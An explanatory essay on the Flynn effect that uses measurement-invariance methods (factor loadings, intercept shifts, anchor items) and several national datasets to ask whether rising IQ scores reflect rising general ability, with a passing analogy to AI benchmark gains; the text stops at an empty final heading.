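# The Flynn effect as a precedent for rising test scores without rising general ability

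## What rose on IQ tests in the twentieth century, and why was it a puzzle?

The Flynn effect is the rise in average IQ test performance from one generation to the next. Scores rose by about three IQ points a decade through most of the twentieth century, and researchers have found the effect on every inhabited continent. It is named after James Flynn, a political scientist whose 1984 and 1987 papers gave the first systematic account of it. Earlier psychologists had noticed rising scores but mostly attributed them to statistical artifacts or unrepresentative samples. Psychologists still disagree about whether people became more intelligent as their scores rose. People who track artificial intelligence now face a similar question, because they often interpret yearly gains on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to score AI models, as growth in general capability.

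### How an IQ is made

An IQ test combines scores from separate tasks, called subtests, into one number. The most popular IQ tests are the Wechsler scales, which have one version for adults (the WAIS) and another for children (the WISC). On the newest adult edition, the WAIS-5 of 2024, seven subtests make up the overall score, called the Full Scale IQ. In Vocabulary, for example, the person defines words. In Similarities they explain what two things have in common, in Block Design they copy a pattern with blocks while being timed, and in Matrix Reasoning they pick the piece that completes a pattern of shapes.

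A count of right answers means little by itself, so the publisher first gives the test to a norming sample, a large group chosen to resemble the population. For the WAIS-5 this was 2,020 people aged 16 to 90, whose age, sex, ethnicity, education and region closely matched the American census, as Winter, Trudel and Kaufman (2024), in *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*, describe. The publisher then sets the sample's average at 100 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average, at 15:

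IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − sample average) ÷ sample standard deviation

If people in a test's reference sample average 40 right answers with a standard deviation of 8, someone with 48 right answers gets an IQ of 115. An IQ therefore shows where someone stands relative to a particular group at a particular date. Each new edition uses a new sample, whose average is again set to 100. A population whose raw scores climbed steadily for a century would still average 100 on each new edition, which is one reason the rise went unexplored for so long.

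### Two ways to see the rise

Researchers can get around the resetting by giving the same people an old edition and a new one. When Flynn compared two editions of the children's test this way, children who averaged 100 on the edition with norms from 1972 averaged 108 on the edition with norms from 1947 and 1948. Because the same children took both, the eight points cannot reflect a difference in their ability. They scored higher on the older edition because it compared them with children of the late 1940s, who had performed worse on average. Eight points in about 25 years is slightly more than three points a decade.

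Such comparisons must account for practice, since people do better on the second test they take. Adults under 70 who took the WAIS-5 twice, about a month apart, gained 3.7 points from practice alone. Researchers therefore give some participants the old edition first and the others the new edition first, then average the results.

The other approach is to give the same test to successive cohorts, meaning groups of people born, or tested, at about the same time. Neisser (1997) explains in *Rising Scores on Intelligence Tests* that all 18-year-old men in the Netherlands took the same test of abstract reasoning for military induction. Their average rose by about 20 points between 1952 and 1982. Because the draft took in nearly all young men, a change in who took the test is unlikely to explain the rise. Flynn recalled in *Solving the IQ Puzzle* (2007) that he "found a bombshell in my letterbox"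 when the Dutch figures reached him in November 1984.

The two approaches agree when researchers can apply both to the same children. *To g or Not to g?* (2026), a study of children aged 7 to 15, found that later cohorts scored about three points a decade higher on the Full Scale. It also found that moving to a newly normed edition lowered scores, by 2.9 to 6.7 points where the drop was statistically significant.

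### The size and course of the gains

Pietschnig and Voracek (2015), in *One Century of Global IQ Gains*, pooled results from 271 samples covering almost four million people in 31 countries from 1909 to 2013. Full Scale scores rose by 2.8 points a decade, close to the three points a decade that psychologists usually quote from American data. Over the whole period, scores rose by about 30 points, or two standard deviations.

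The rate depended on the kind of task. Scores rose by 0.41 points a year on fluid tests, which need almost no prior knowledge, such as finding the next number in the series 2, 4, 6, 8. They rose by only 0.21 points a year on crystallized tests, which draw on learned knowledge, such as the meanings of words or the capital of a country. On spatial tests, in which people turn objects around in their heads, they rose by 0.30 points a year.

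The pace also changed over time. Full Scale gains were 0.8 points a decade in the early part of the century, then 7.2 from the 1920s until 1935. They fell to 2.1 between 1935 and 1947, rose to 3.0 until the mid-1970s, and were 2.3 after that. The familiar three points a decade is an average over these different periods. Gains also differed between countries. In rural Kenya, scores rose by about 1.8 points a year between 1984 and 1998.

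Even the larger gains on fluid than on crystallized tests do not appear everywhere. Pietschnig, Voracek and Formann (2010), in *Pervasiveness of the IQ Rise*, collected average scores on two German vocabulary tests that had kept their original norms, and found gains of about 3.5 points a decade between 1971 and 2007. The samples were mostly small and unrepresentative, and many consisted of patients. A cruder calculation, using only the first and last few years of data, gave 2.3 points a decade on one test and 0.6 on the other, so the rise itself looks more certain than its exact rate.

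The gains differ most between individual subtests. On the American children's test, Flynn found a gain of 24 points on Similarities over 55 years, compared with about three points each on Vocabulary, Arithmetic and Information (a test of general knowledge). The Full Scale IQ, which combines all of these, rose by about 18 points.

### Where the gains have slowed or reversed

Danish scores peaked in the early 1990s and then began to fall. Scores have also declined in Finland, and gains in Norway and Sweden had stopped by the 2000s. Across all countries in Pietschnig and Voracek's data, crystallized scores barely changed between 1987 and 2011, while fluid scores kept rising at about half their earlier pace.

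Newer studies find that score trends differ by ability. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a University of Vienna meta-analysis of more than 3,000 score changes up to 2025, reports trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30. *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence* (2025) reports that among Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, scores on verbal analogies fell by 0.30 points a year between 1992 and 2016, while verbal fluency rose by 0.32. That comparison rests on about 200 people in two selective professions. In Norway, calculation scores have fallen, and RiotIQ's *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, a test company's summary of a 2025 study, reports that the researchers attribute the fall to schools shifting from hand calculation towards conceptual mathematics.

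In the United States, the debate is about the WAIS-5. Winter and colleagues used the publisher's data on 186 people who took both the WAIS-5 and its predecessor, the WAIS-IV, whose norms date from 2007 and 2008. They averaged 101.6 on the WAIS-IV and 99.7 on the WAIS-5, which implies a rise of 1.2 points a decade. The same comparison one edition earlier showed a rise of 2.6 points a decade. The rate was also 1.2 in a second group of 98 sixteen-year-olds who took the WAIS-5 and the current children's test.

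The difference has practical consequences. Under American guidelines, clinicians subtract 0.3 points from an IQ score for every year since the test was normed. Winter and colleagues describe a man on death row who scored 80 on the WAIS-IV in 2024. His state bars the execution of people with intellectual disability, but accepts that diagnosis only at an adjusted score of 75 or below. The standard correction lowers his score to 75, while a correction of 1.2 points a decade would lower it only to 78.

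An anonymous reviewer of Winter and colleagues' paper pointed to its small samples, a weakness they concede. They also suggest that the slowdown could partly reflect a different mix of tasks, because the Full Scale IQ now uses seven subtests instead of ten and gives less weight to working memory and processing speed. A year later, the same three psychologists (Trudel, Winter and Kaufman) published subtest figures in *Digging In* that make it hard to attribute the whole slowdown to the mix. They compared 17 subtest scores with their WAIS-IV counterparts. For adults, none rose by three points a decade, and 13 rose by 1.3 points or less, or fell. Similarities (2.8 points) and the fluid reasoning subtests were still rising at close to the old rate. Revisions within the subtests remain a possible cause, as does the pandemic, which fell between the two normings.

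Trudel and colleagues also report reversals among the sixteen-year-olds, including falls of 1.5 points a decade on Vocabulary and 2.0 on Arithmetic. But the sample included only 98 teenagers, and the 95% confidence interval for every decline in this group includes zero, so the declines may be sampling noise.

### The general factor

To ask whether intelligence rose along with the scores, psychologists need some idea of what the scores have in common. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, even seemingly unrelated ones. Similarly, people who score above average on vocabulary tests tend to score above average on block patterns and mental arithmetic. Scores on different mental tests all correlate positively, a finding psychologists call the positive manifold.

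Spearman's explanation was that one general ability contributes to performance on all of them. Researchers can't observe this ability directly, so they infer it from the pattern of correlations, using factor analysis. An ability inferred this way is called a latent variable, or factor. A subtest's loading is how strongly its scores depend on the factor, and it usually lies between 0 (no dependence) and 1 (complete dependence). In the simplest model, which has a single factor, the correlation between two subtests equals the product of their loadings, so two subtests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56.

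The general factor, g, accounts for the positive correlations among all kinds of mental tests. It typically accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. Flynn explains g loadings by comparing them to cooking. A talented chef will outdo the average person by more at making a soufflé than at scrambling eggs. Similarly, people with high IQs beat the average by the most on the subtests with the highest g loadings, which tend to be the more complex ones.

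Factor analysis of this kind works on differences between people who take the tests at about the same time. If everybody's vocabulary score went up by ten points overnight, all the correlations would stay exactly as they were, and so would the loadings. A very strong g factor within each generation therefore cannot establish that g is what changed between generations. (The correlations may be shifting as well. *Inconsistent Flynn effect patterns may be due to a decreasing positive manifold*, a comparison of cohorts from 2005 and 2024, raises the possibility that they have weakened.)

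The uneven gains on the children's test gave Flynn reason to doubt that a rise in g explained them. The Similarities and Information subtests have much the same g loading, so a rise in g alone should have lifted both by similar amounts, but Similarities gained about 12 times as much as Information.

### Flynn's puzzle

The size of the gains was even harder to reconcile with a rise in intelligence. Flynn calculated that if the average American today has an IQ of 100, Americans in 1900 averaged between 50 and 70. The figure is 70 if scores rose three points a decade over the century, and 50 if they rose five, his estimate for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test of abstract patterns on which scores have risen especially fast.

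Clinicians treat an IQ of around 70 or below as a sign of intellectual disability if the person also has trouble coping with everyday life. About two people in a hundred score that low on current norms. If the average in 1900 was 70 on those norms, half the population would have scored that low, and if it was 50, about nine in ten would have. It is implausible that so many people were intellectually disabled in a society that ran farms, railways and law courts, and Flynn did not believe it.

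The figure of 50 may project a recent trend too far back, since Flynn had few American data on Raven's and relied on comparisons with other countries. The figure of 70 is better supported. Pietschnig and Voracek's gains since 1909 add up to about 30 points without extrapolation, although the sum links many different tests and populations. The problem also appears between recent generations. By Flynn's reckoning, gains on the Full Scale and on Raven's put today's adults nine to 15 points above their parents and the same distance below their children. Gaps that large should be noticeable in ordinary conversation, but he saw no sign that a recent high-school graduate would have to make allowances for a grandfather with the same schooling.

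When the Dutch data arrived, Flynn thought that either children had become far brighter than their parents or IQ tests were, at least in some circumstances, poor measures of intelligence. He later found this choice too crude, because a population can improve greatly at some mental tasks and hardly at all at others. The rise in scores is beyond serious doubt, but it is far too large to interpret as a general rise in intelligence.

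## How can a test score rise more than the ability it measures?

A test score depends partly on things other than the ability it is meant to measure. If schools began to drill pupils in the kind of puzzle that appears on IQ tests, for example, the pupils would solve more of those puzzles even if they reasoned no better. To tell this kind of gain from a gain in ability, psychologists test for measurement invariance, which means that people of equal ability get the same score on average, whichever generation they belong to. Generations can still differ in ability, and therefore in average score, when this condition holds.

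### A formula for subtest scores

The simplest model assumes that a single ability contributes to all the subtests. Wicherts and Dolan (2010), in *Measurement invariance in confirmatory factor analysis*, write a person's score on a subtest as:

score = intercept + loading × ability + residual

The loading is how many points the expected score rises when ability rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score for someone at the zero point of the ability scale, which researchers usually set at the average of one of the cohorts. The residual covers everything that makes a person score above or below expectation, including luck and any skill that helps only on this subtest.

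Residuals average zero within a cohort, so they drop out of the cohort's average score:

average score = intercept + loading × average ability

If measurement is invariant, a subtest has the same intercept and the same loading in both cohorts. Subtracting the earlier cohort's average from the later cohort's then gives:

gain on a subtest = loading × gain in ability

Subtests can therefore gain different amounts, but only in proportion to their loadings, so a subtest with twice the loading of another should gain twice as much. Real data can easily deviate from this pattern, because researchers estimate loadings from differences between people within a cohort, while gains are differences between cohorts.

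If a subtest gains more than its loading allows, something besides the ability must have raised its scores. The model treats the excess as a shift in the intercept:

gain on a subtest = loading × gain in ability + intercept shift

An intercept shift gives everyone in the later cohort the same number of extra points, which psychologists call uniform bias. If the loading also changes, the number of extra points depends on a person's ability, and the bias is non-uniform.

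### A worked example

Suppose three subtests, A, B and C, have loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and average ability rises by half a standard deviation between two cohorts. The table gives each subtest's gain in units of its own standard deviation.

| Subtest | Loading | Gain predicted from ability | Observed gain | Intercept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
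| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

Subtest C depends least on the ability but gained the most. The average gain is 0.53 standard deviations, of which the rise in ability explains only 0.30. The other 0.23 comes from the intercept shift on C, which may be due to the later cohort having had more practice at that sort of task.

The difference is easier to see on the IQ scale, where a standard deviation is 15 points. Multiplying the loadings in pairs gives correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 between the subtests, so their sum has a standard deviation of 2.25. The gains add up to 1.60, which is 0.71 standard deviations of the sum, or nearly 11 IQ points. Ability rose by half a standard deviation, or 7.5 points, but contributed only six points to the rise in IQ because the subtests measure it imperfectly.

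### The ladder of tests

Real data contain sampling noise, and most IQ tests measure several abilities at once, so researchers use multigroup confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which subtests depend on which abilities and fit this model to both cohorts together. They then require more and more of its parameters to be equal across the cohorts, checking after each new restriction whether the model still fits. Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues (2004) applied this method to the Flynn effect in *Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?*

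| Step | What must be equal across cohorts | What researchers may do if the model fits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural invariance | Which subtests depend on which abilities | Use the same set of abilities to describe both cohorts |
| Metric invariance | Also the loadings | Compare how abilities relate to other things, but not their average levels |
| Scalar (or strong) invariance | Also the intercepts | Attribute differences in average scores to differences in average ability |
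| Strict invariance | Also the residual variances, meaning how widely scores spread among people of equal ability | Treat the subtests as measuring the abilities in the same way in both cohorts |

Researchers disagree about how much measurement invariance a test must show before group averages can be compared. Fischer and Karl (2019) consider equal intercepts enough in *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*. Wicherts and Dolan also require equal residual variances, and they test these before the intercepts.

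When researchers test the intercepts, they must let average ability differ between the cohorts. Otherwise the model could represent a real gain in ability only as intercept shifts.

The intercept step matters most for the Flynn effect because only it can detect a uniform rise on one subtest, which leaves the correlations and loadings unchanged. Researchers often skip this step. Wicherts and Dolan cite a survey of 110 invariance studies published in 2005, only 27 of which tested the intercepts. Researchers concluded that their test was invariant in 69 of the studies, but only 16 of those 69 could rule out intercept differences.

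### How researchers judge the fit

Wicherts and Dolan use data from the RAKIT, a Dutch intelligence test for children, to show how much this omission can matter. They compared 196 children from the Dutch majority with 131 children of Moroccan or Turkish descent, all about seven years old. These groups differ in background rather than date of birth, but the method is the same for cohorts. An earlier team had tested the loadings but not the intercepts, and concluded that the test showed "only little bias" against minority children.

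The oldest measure of fit is chi-square, which summarizes how far the model's averages, variances and correlations are from those in the data. An extra restriction can't improve the match, so chi-square normally rises at each step, and researchers test whether it rises by more than chance would explain. When Wicherts and Dolan required equal loadings, which added eight restrictions, chi-square rose by only 4.6, an increase that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). Requiring equal intercepts also added eight restrictions, because differences in four abilities now had to explain the differences in average score on all 12 subtests. Chi-square then rose by 69.9, far more than chance would produce.

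Chi-square grows with sample size, and every model simplifies reality, so with enough people any model will fail. Researchers therefore look at other measures too. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) estimates how badly the model approximates the population, taking the model's complexity into account. Wicherts and Dolan regard values below 0.06 as a good fit, while *Two failures of Spearman's hypothesis* (Dolan, Roorda and Wicherts, 2004) uses a limit of 0.05. Akaike's information criterion (AIC) compares models, adding a penalty for each number a model estimates, and lower values are better. On the RAKIT, requiring equal intercepts raised the RMSEA from 0.054 to 0.077 and the AIC from 299 to 356, so both measures, like chi-square, counted against equal intercepts.

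They can also conflict. Fischer and Karl analysed a questionnaire in which employees in Brazil and New Zealand reported how often they helped colleagues and suggested improvements at work. Requiring equal intercepts raised chi-square by 137 for ten restrictions, a clear failure. But the RMSEA changed by just 0.003, and another common measure, the comparative fit index (CFI), by 0.009. Both changes are below the usual limit of 0.01, so a researcher who relied on them would accept the restriction. (Fischer and Karl warn that their model did not fit very well even before they added restrictions.)

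The limits are conventions. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (2026), for example, allows the RMSEA to change by up to 0.03 when loadings are set equal and by up to 0.015 when intercepts are. A report that a test "failed invariance" therefore means little unless it gives the size of the failure, especially if the sample was large.

### Partial invariance

When equal intercepts fit badly, researchers use modification indices to try to find which subtests are responsible. These indices estimate how much chi-square would fall if researchers dropped a given restriction. They can then let a few intercepts differ and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. The subtests whose intercepts stay equal serve as anchors that define the common scale for comparing the groups. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026), which applies the method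 to a survey of political attitudes, treats partial invariance as enough to estimate differences in the average level of a latent variable.

When Wicherts and Dolan let three of the RAKIT's intercepts differ between the groups, the RMSEA fell back to 0.052 and the AIC to 292. They could then calculate how much of each gap the abilities explained. On Verbal Meaning, a vocabulary subtest, the groups differed by 11.2 points. Ability accounted for 4.3 of those points (the loading of 0.735 times the estimated ability difference of 5.83), and the intercept difference accounted for the other 6.9. On Learning Names, ability accounted for 0.8 of the 5.9 points. The intercept differences on these two subtests, along with a smaller one on Storytelling, lowered the minority children's IQs by about seven points.

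The likely causes are that most of the minority children were not native speakers of Dutch and that Learning Names used names from fairy tales they might never have heard.

These estimates depend on the quality of the anchors. *Parent-Adolescent Discrepancies in Perceiving Parental Psychological Control and Autonomy Support* follows a common rule that each factor needs at least two measures with equal intercepts. It also cites a simulation in which comparisons could still be unbiased when up to 80% of the items differed between groups. But researchers using a real test have to work out which items are stable, whereas the designers of a simulation already know because they made them so.

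The RAKIT's memory factor does not meet the rule of two because it has only two subtests, Learning Names and Memory Span. Once Wicherts and Dolan let the intercept of Learning Names differ, Memory Span alone determined the estimated difference in memory, which was 0.6 points. If they had trusted Learning Names instead, the estimate would have been 4.9 points, and Memory Span would have appeared biased in favour of the minority children. The fairy-tale names in Learning Names are a good reason to prefer their choice, but that reason comes from the subtest's content, not from the statistics.

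### What an intercept shift can mean

Psychologists call an intercept difference "bias", but the extra points can reflect a real skill. In Spain and the Netherlands, men had a higher intercept than women on Information, the Wechsler subtest of general knowledge. Wicherts and Dolan connect this with other evidence that men know more of the facts such tests cover, although the sexes did not differ significantly in the broader verbal ability. A psychologist measuring general knowledge would count this as a real difference, and it is bias only if Information is used to measure the broader ability.

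The same applies to generations. If people became much better at one kind of task, their scores on that subtest would rise more than any gain in the ability the subtests share could explain, and this would appear as an intercept shift. But familiar wording, easier instructions or better guessing could also cause an intercept shift, and the statistical test doesn't identify which cause is responsible.

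The result also depends on how researchers group the subtests into factors in their model. A factor is whatever its subtests have in common, so a subtest can show an intercept difference when assigned to one factor but not when assigned to another.

### The same problem in single questions

Researchers can look for the same problem in individual questions, using item response theory. This family of models relates a person's ability to the probability of a right answer, and some composite indices of AI capability use a similar formula. In a common version, which Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, describe, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer is:

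log-odds = discrimination × ability + intercept

Discrimination corresponds to the loading, since it reflects how sharply a question separates people of high and low ability. A question shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose a vocabulary question has an intercept of zero, so someone of average ability (also zero) has a 50% chance of getting it right. If the word becomes more common and the intercept rises by 0.8, a person of the same ability in the next generation has a 69% chance.

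A few questions like this can produce an intercept shift for a whole subtest. Their effects can cancel out if some questions become easier and others harder. But small changes in the same direction can add up to a large change in the total score, even when no single question stands out.

### The limits of a failed test

If the intercept test fails, a rise in the measured abilities cannot explain all of the gains, though it may explain some of them. In the worked example, the test would fail because of subtest C even though ability rose by half a standard deviation. It would fail in the same way if ability had not risen at all and the gains were 0, 0 and 0.70. To find out how much ability rose, researchers need a model of partial invariance and anchors they can trust.

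Some researchers are more cautious. Dolan and colleagues re-analysed Dutch and South African data on differences between ethnic groups, which earlier researchers had attributed mainly to g. They rejected invariance for both datasets and concluded that the data could not show what role g played, if any. Fischer and Karl also defend not comparing groups when a test fails invariance. This caution makes sense when most of the subtests are suspect, but it discards useful information when only one or two are.

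The choice of anchors can greatly change the estimated rise in ability. In the worked example, A and B served as anchors and C appeared biased. If researchers used C as the anchor instead, its gain of 0.90 and loading of 0.4 would imply that ability rose by 2.25 standard deviations, or about 34 IQ points. A and B should then have gained 1.80 and 1.35. Since they gained only 0.40 and 0.30, both would appear to have become much harder. The two accounts fit the averages equally well, but whichever anchor researchers choose, C gained too much relative to A and B for ability alone to explain the difference.

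This also happens with real tests. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) compares two groups who took a 13-question exam in back-to-back sessions. With the first question as the anchor, almost all the others appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups. An automatic selection rule chose the twelfth question as the anchor instead.

Statisticians have tried to avoid choosing anchors by hand. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) develops a method that, in effect, selects the explanation with the least total change in the questions. Wallin and Huang illustrate this with five questions. Three are unchanged, and two have become easier, by 0.6 and 0.8. If researchers wrongly use the most changed question as the anchor, they overestimate the gain in ability by 0.8, and the three unchanged questions seem to have become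 harder. The automatic method avoids this mistake because the explanation with the least total change treats those three questions as unchanged.

But the method assumes that most questions have stayed the same. Wallin and Huang describe the opposite case, in which many questions change in the same direction, as an unsolved problem. This could realistically happen over several generations, since longer schooling or more experience with tests could make most questions easier at once.

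### The limits of a passed test

A test can also pass when ability has not risen. Suppose that growing familiarity with tests raised the intercepts of A, B and C by 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, while ability stayed the same. Those are exactly the gains that a rise of 0.5 in ability would produce, because the shifts are proportional to the loadings:

loading × ability + loading × 0.5 = loading × (ability + 0.5)

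The left side describes people of unchanged ability with inflated scores, and the right side describes people whose ability has risen. Both give the same scores for every person on every subtest, so no analysis of the scores can tell them apart. This kind of inflation could plausibly occur, because skill at taking tests might help most on complex subtests, which tend to have the highest loadings.

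A pass is still evidence for a real gain, because any other influence would have to raise the subtest scores nearly in proportion to their loadings to produce the same result. The evidence is stronger when there are many subtests with very different loadings. It is weak when the loadings are nearly equal, because then anything that raised all the scores by a similar amount would pass. When the subtests measure several abilities, a pass doesn't show that g rose, since the gains could be in the separate abilities. Dolan and colleagues note that in earlier American comparisons where the tests did appear unbiased, several competing models fitted about equally well, so it was hard to establish that g was central.

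Partial invariance has the same limitation. In the worked example, the scores on A and B imply that ability rose by half a standard deviation, but they would imply the same if practice had raised them by 0.40 and 0.30 instead. To decide between these explanations, researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as whether the later cohort also does better at other tasks that require the ability.

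## Did IQ tests measure the same thing in successive generations?

Wicherts and colleagues tested five sets of IQ data from three countries and found that full measurement invariance failed in all five. They collected new Dutch data for three of the comparisons and re-analysed other researchers' figures for Denmark and Estonia.

| Test | Who took it | Cohorts | Years apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAIS | Dutch adults | 1967–68 and 1998–99 | 31 |
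| Differential Aptitude Test (DAT) | Dutch pupils | 1984 and 1995 | 11 |
| RAKIT | Dutch children | 1982 and 1993 | 11 |
| Military draft test | Danish men | 1988 and 1998 | 10 |
| National Intelligence Test | Estonian schoolchildren | mid-1930s and late 1990s | about 60 |

Measurement invariance failed over ten years as well as over sixty, so the problem isn't confined to very old tests. But the size of the failure varied a great deal, and so did the gain in ability that remained after the researchers allowed for it.

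### Dutch adults, 1967 to 1999

The WAIS comparison covers the longest period of the three Dutch comparisons. It compares 1,100 people who took the test in 1967 and 1968 with 77 who took it in 1998 and 1999. The later cohort scored higher on every subtest. The smallest gain was 0.51 standard deviations on Digit Span, in which people repeat strings of numbers, and the largest was 1.48 on Similarities. These equal about 8 and 22 points on the IQ scale.

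Wicherts and colleagues used a model with three abilities, roughly verbal comprehension, perceptual organization and memory. The model fitted the data acceptably when its loadings were set equal across the two cohorts, so the subtests were related to the three abilities in much the same way in both.

The model with equal intercepts did not fit the data. In this model, changes in three abilities must account for the gains on all 11 subtests, which adds eight restrictions. If the restrictions were true, chi-square would rise by about eight on average, and by more than 15.5 only one time in twenty, but it rose by 88.4.

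The later sample has only 77 people, but that does not explain the failure of invariance, because a small sample makes an invariance test less likely to detect a real difference. The small sample does make the gains less precise, with a margin of error of about 3.5 IQ points in either direction on each subtest.

The 77 people may also have been unrepresentative. If they were simply abler than the average Dutch adult of 1999, their scores would be too high by amounts proportional to the subtests' loadings. That would exaggerate the rise in ability but leave the intercepts equal, so the test would not fail. The intercepts would shift only if the sample were unusually good at particular subtests, for instance because its members had more schooling and schooling helps with some tasks much more than others.

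### What was left after two subtests were freed

Most of the misfit came from Similarities and Comprehension, a subtest about practical matters and social rules. When Wicherts and colleagues let the intercepts of these two subtests differ between the cohorts, all three abilities still showed a rise. Part of the Dutch gain was therefore consistent with a gain in ability.

This partial model is fairly well anchored, because nine of the 11 subtests keep equal intercepts. Flynn's data on American children support treating Similarities as an exception, since its scores rose unusually fast there too.

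Three rising abilities need not mean that g rose. Wicherts and colleagues therefore also fitted a second-order model, in which g accounts for the correlations among the three abilities just as the abilities account for the correlations among the subtests. The gains then follow a formula like the one for subtests:

gain in an ability = loading on g × gain in g + remainder

Suppose the three abilities have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on g, and g rises by half a standard deviation. The abilities should then rise by 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35 standard deviations. If the third rose by 0.70 instead, g would explain only half of its gain, and the rest would be specific to that ability.

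In the Dutch data, g rose, but this explained only part of the gain in scores. Some of the rest was in the separate abilities, and some was specific to the Similarities and Comprehension subtests. Of the five comparisons described here, this one most favours a rise in g, although the later sample had only 77 people and g was inferred from just three abilities.

### Danish conscripts, 1988 to 1998

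Denmark provides large samples because almost all young men there take a short test for the draft. The comparison includes 33,833 men tested in 1988 and 25,020 tested in 1998. The test's four subtests are letter matrices, verbal analogies, number series and geometric figures.

With almost 59,000 people, a chi-square test would reject nearly any model, so a significant result means little here, and it is more useful to know which subtests fit badly. Most of the misfit came from Geometric Figures, whose scores changed in a way that the ability shared by all four subtests could not explain. After Wicherts and colleagues allowed for this, a small gain in the shared ability remained.

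That small gain is unsurprising, since Danish scores had almost stopped rising by the 1990s. But the result shows that a total score can mislead even over a short period. The rise in the average looked like a slight general improvement, but much of it came from one kind of puzzle.

### Subtests that became harder

The DAT, the RAKIT and the Estonian test also failed. The bias was uniform, and it affected some subtests but not others.

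Wicherts and colleagues also found subtests biased against the later cohort, which scored lower on them than its ability would predict. If ability rises by half a standard deviation, for example, a subtest with a loading of 0.6 should gain 0.30. If it gains only 0.10, its intercept has fallen by 0.20. The subtest has become harder for people of the same ability, perhaps because its words have gone out of use or schools no longer teach the skill it requires.

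Downward bias means that IQ gains could understate the rise in ability, although the Flynn effect is commonly seen as an inflated measure of a smaller real gain. A total score adds up the intercept shifts on all subtests, so upward and downward shifts partly cancel out, and several outdated subtests could make the total gain too small. Researchers therefore have to estimate the shift on each subtest to determine whether the IQ gain is too large or too small, because failed invariance alone does not show which.

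Outdated content is a particular concern in Estonia, where about six decades separate the cohorts. The Estonian psychologists who first compared them used the method of correlated vectors, a simpler check of whether scores rose most on the subtests with the highest g loadings. That check does not separate changes in intercepts from changes in ability.

### Changes in single questions

Analyses of subtest scores can show which subtest shifted, but not which questions within it. Item response theory can identify the questions. Beaujean and Osterlind (2008) applied it to American children in a long-running national survey in *Using Item Response Theory to Assess the Flynn Effect*. They point out that the method can distinguish between a real rise in intelligence, a change in the properties of the questions, and a combination of the two.

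The psychologist André Flieller had already used this approach in 1988 to compare two generations of French children. He applied the Rasch model, a version of item response theory in which all questions have the same discrimination. Under this model, children with the same total score should have the same chance of answering any question correctly, whatever their generation. Flieller found that about two-thirds of the test's 64 questions were biased, so children of different generations could reach the same total by tending to get different questions right.

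That leaves only about 21 questions as possible anchors, so methods that assume most questions have stayed the same would be unreliable. The two-thirds figure may be somewhat too high. If ability rises, scores improve more on questions that discriminate sharply than on those that discriminate weakly. The Rasch model assumes that all questions discriminate equally, so these uneven gains can be misclassified as bias.

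The problem also affects tests with no words or facts to go out of date, such as Raven's matrices. Fox and Mitchum (2013) found violations of measurement invariance on Raven's between people born around 1940 and people born around 1990, meaning that the test did not measure the same thing in the same way in both groups.

### Rises and falls on the same test

Every subtest on an intelligence test normally has a positive loading on g. A change in g alone should therefore move all the scores in the same direction, though by different amounts. When some scores rise while others fall, a change in a single ability cannot explain both.

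Norway has the best data on this question, because its armed forces have given young men the same test, with unrevised questions, every year since the 1950s. For several decades, nearly every young man took it. *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal* (Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree, 2025) analysed the test's three subtests: figure matrices, word similarities and mathematical reasoning. Average scores rose until 1993, mainly because of gains on the matrices, and later fell because of declines on the other two.

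Nordmo and colleagues used multigroup factor analysis and a multiple indicator multiple cause (MIMIC) model. In a MIMIC model, the year of testing can affect a subtest by changing general ability, which then changes all the subtests, or by changing that subtest directly, which is called an intercept shift. The researchers attribute both the rise and the fall in scores mainly to intercept shifts.

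The blogger Cremieux reports in *The Demise of the Flynn Effect* that the loadings in the Norwegian analysis varied over the years, and that the model fitted unacceptably badly whenever the researchers required equal intercepts. The Norwegian test therefore failed at an earlier step than the Dutch WAIS, whose loadings stayed about the same.

What this implies about general ability is less clear. In the abstract, Nordmo and colleagues write that the gains "do not uniformly translate" to a rise in general mental ability. Cremieux quotes a stronger claim, that the changes in scores "do not reflect changes in latent intelligence". That claim is hard to establish with three subtests. If we assume the mathematics questions stayed equally hard for people of the same ability, general ability hardly rose and the matrices became much easier. If we assume this of the matrices instead, general ability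 rose a lot and the mathematics and word questions became harder. The second account is less plausible for mathematics because its questions did not change, but they could have become harder for students who were taught less hand calculation.

RiotIQ concludes more cautiously that scores from different years cannot be compared directly, so they cannot show whether the young men of 1993 were smarter than their parents. The Norwegian data are strong evidence against treating the average score as a measure of general ability, but much weaker evidence that general ability stayed the same.

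Spanish students show a similar mixture of gains and losses. Colom, García and colleagues (2023), in *Generational intelligence tests score changes in Spain*, gave the same eight tests to 311 university freshmen in 1991 and 349 in 2022. The overall gain was 3.5 IQ points, little more than one point a decade. The later students did better on abstract and quantitative reasoning, vocabulary and verbal comprehension, but worse on rote calculation, mental rotation, finding identical figures and a test of verbal meanings.

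The language results are the most informative because vocabulary scores rose while verbal meanings scores fell. A change in verbal ability, let alone in g, could not produce both. The 3.5-point figure is uncertain because freshmen are a selected group and Spanish universities may have drawn on a different part of the population in 2022. But a general difference in ability between the two intakes would not push closely related tests in opposite directions. Colom and colleagues take the results as support for Flynn's view that specific skills can change between generations while the structure of intelligence within each generation stays much the same.

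### Recent changes that pass

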